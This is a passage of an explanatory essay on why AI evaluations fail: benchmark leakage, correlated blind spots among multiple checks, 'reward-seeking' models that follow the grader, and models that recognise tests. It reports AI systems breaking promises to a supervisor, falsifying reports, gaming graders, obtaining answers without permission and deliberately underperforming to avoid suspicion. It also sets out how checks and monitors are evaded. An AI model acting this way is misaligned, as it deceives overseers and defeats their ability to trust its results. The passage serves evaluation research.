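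Repeated use of a test set can therefore do less damage in practice than in Dwork's experiment. Language models can overfit more directly, because their training data can include the test itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four base models, which have had only their initial training on text. It gave each model a test question and let the model keep writing after its answer. Some then reproduced other questions from the same test, with the official answers. The paper then recalculated each average over 20 benchmark entries, counting every recited item as wrong.

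| Base model | Original average | Recited items counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE fell from first to last after the adjustment. It had recited 96% of one set of programming problems, including a typo in the original. The adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved some of the recited problems anyway, but it also misses any item that a model memorised and did not recite.

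The evidence is less direct for finished agents. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared scores on 89 programming tasks with scores on slightly altered versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 13.3 points lower on the altered versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 15.8 points lower. Given Recht's results, drops of this size may only mean that the altered tasks are harder.

Recall of hidden rules is harder to explain away. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach without giving any vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. An AI judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. A model could guess some rules from general knowledge. But in an earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, the model kept following a hidden rule after they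 changed the task to contradict it, which a model making sensible guesses would not do.

### Several independent checks

If one held-out check can fail, a developer can add more. Suppose the policy games some of its outputs, and each check detects a gamed output with probability s, regardless of what the other checks find. One check misses it with probability 1 − s, two both miss it with probability (1 − s)², and K checks all miss it with probability

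(1 − s)^K.

If a share g of all outputs is gamed, the share that is gamed and still undetected after K checks is g(1 − s)^K, which can't exceed (1 − s)^K because g is at most 1. With s = 0.8, three checks leave at most 0.8% of outputs gamed and undetected. If the checks have different detection rates, the bound is the product of their miss rates.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) derives this bound for personal assistants that report on their own success, but applies it to the share of *claimed successes* that are false. The bound doesn't always hold for that share. Suppose a policy games 90 of 100 outputs and two checks each detect 80% of the gamed ones. On average, 3.6 gamed outputs get through alongside the 10 honest ones, so about 26% of the approved work is gamed, although the bound is 4%. A developer who wants to trust approved work also needs to know how often the policy games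 its outputs.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI judges on simulated customer service. The judge with generic instructions approved 17.3% of the failed runs, and the judge with instructions derived from labelled examples approved 11.5%. If their errors were independent, both would approve the same failed run only 2.0% of the time. But the generic judge approved every failed run that the better judge approved, so requiring both to approve still let 11.5% through. The sample was small, equivalent to 9 and 6 errors in 52 failed runs, and both judges used the same underlying model, which makes this close to the worst case.

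Even a modest overlap in what the checks miss limits how much extra checks can help. In the next table, each check detects 80% of gamed outputs. In the last column, all the checks share a blind spot that contains 10% of gamed outputs.

| Number of checks | Missed by all, independent errors | Missed by all, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
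| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Training can make this worse. If the training evaluator has the same blind spot, it rewards the policy for shifting its gaming there, and the 10% grows. Something like this probably happened to Liu and colleagues. Their reasoning judges had learned from the held-out judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When they trained reasoning judges on the scores alone, the resulting policies fooled the training judge but not the held-out judge. The smaller of these judges agreed with the held-out judge on ordinary answers almost as well as before (85.1 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement). This suggests that the earlier judges had picked up the held-out judge's weaknesses by learning from its reasoning.

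Checks of different kinds are less likely to fail on the same cases. For a coding agent, hidden tests, a log of the files it opened and a person reading a sample of the code would probably miss fewer of the same problems than three AI judges would. Detection rates also have to be measured on the policy being tested. The tampering detector that Uesato and colleagues built caught every case before an agent trained against it, but missed many afterward.

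### Models that follow the grader

All of this assumes that a policy learns tricks that work on its training evaluator and may fail on others. A policy could instead learn the more general strategy of working out what any grader rewards and providing it. Højmark and colleagues call this *reward-seeking* and define it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

It is hard to observe, because a reward-seeker and a model that shares its developers' aims act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore separated the two:

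1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, from a fictional world in which the grader rewards one thing and the developers or users want the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

They did this with checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

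| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader, so the late checkpoint's choices mostly matched the grader's preference rather than its developers'. A second test, on falsifying reports, had a similar result.

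The researchers also tested models from four points in the run on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models followed the grader's preference more often as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was between users and leadership, or between either of them and European law, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the later models were not simply more suggestible. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others, and it comes from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for the results.

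A model like the late checkpoint can score well on a held-out evaluator without training against it, if it can predict what the evaluator rewards. How much this matters depends on the test. To pass a hidden test that rewards a working compiler, the model still has to be able to build one, so the test still measures something useful. But a model that predicts that a test rewards honesty may be able to pass by being honest only on that test.

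### Tests that the model recognises

A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. This is partly why Højmark and colleagues put the false beliefs into training documents rather than prompts. When a prompt stated what the grader preferred, some models treated the statement as a trap. GPT-5.5, for example, took the contrast between grader and user for a test and wrote the code that the user wanted. The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

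Other evidence suggests that reasoning about graders isn't rare. Two o3 checkpoints did so openly in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. Reading a model's reasoning won't catch every case. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. They also describe an Anthropic model that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A developer who checked only for implausibly high scores would have missed the cheating.

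A held-out test can become much less informative if the model recognises it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model games its tasks in ordinary use, and a held-out test would catch such a model 80% of the time and never flag an honest one. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 5%. Now suppose that a model that games its tasks recognises the test 90% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test then catches it only 8% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only from 20% to about 19%. Adding more tests of the same kind won't help much if the model recognises them all.
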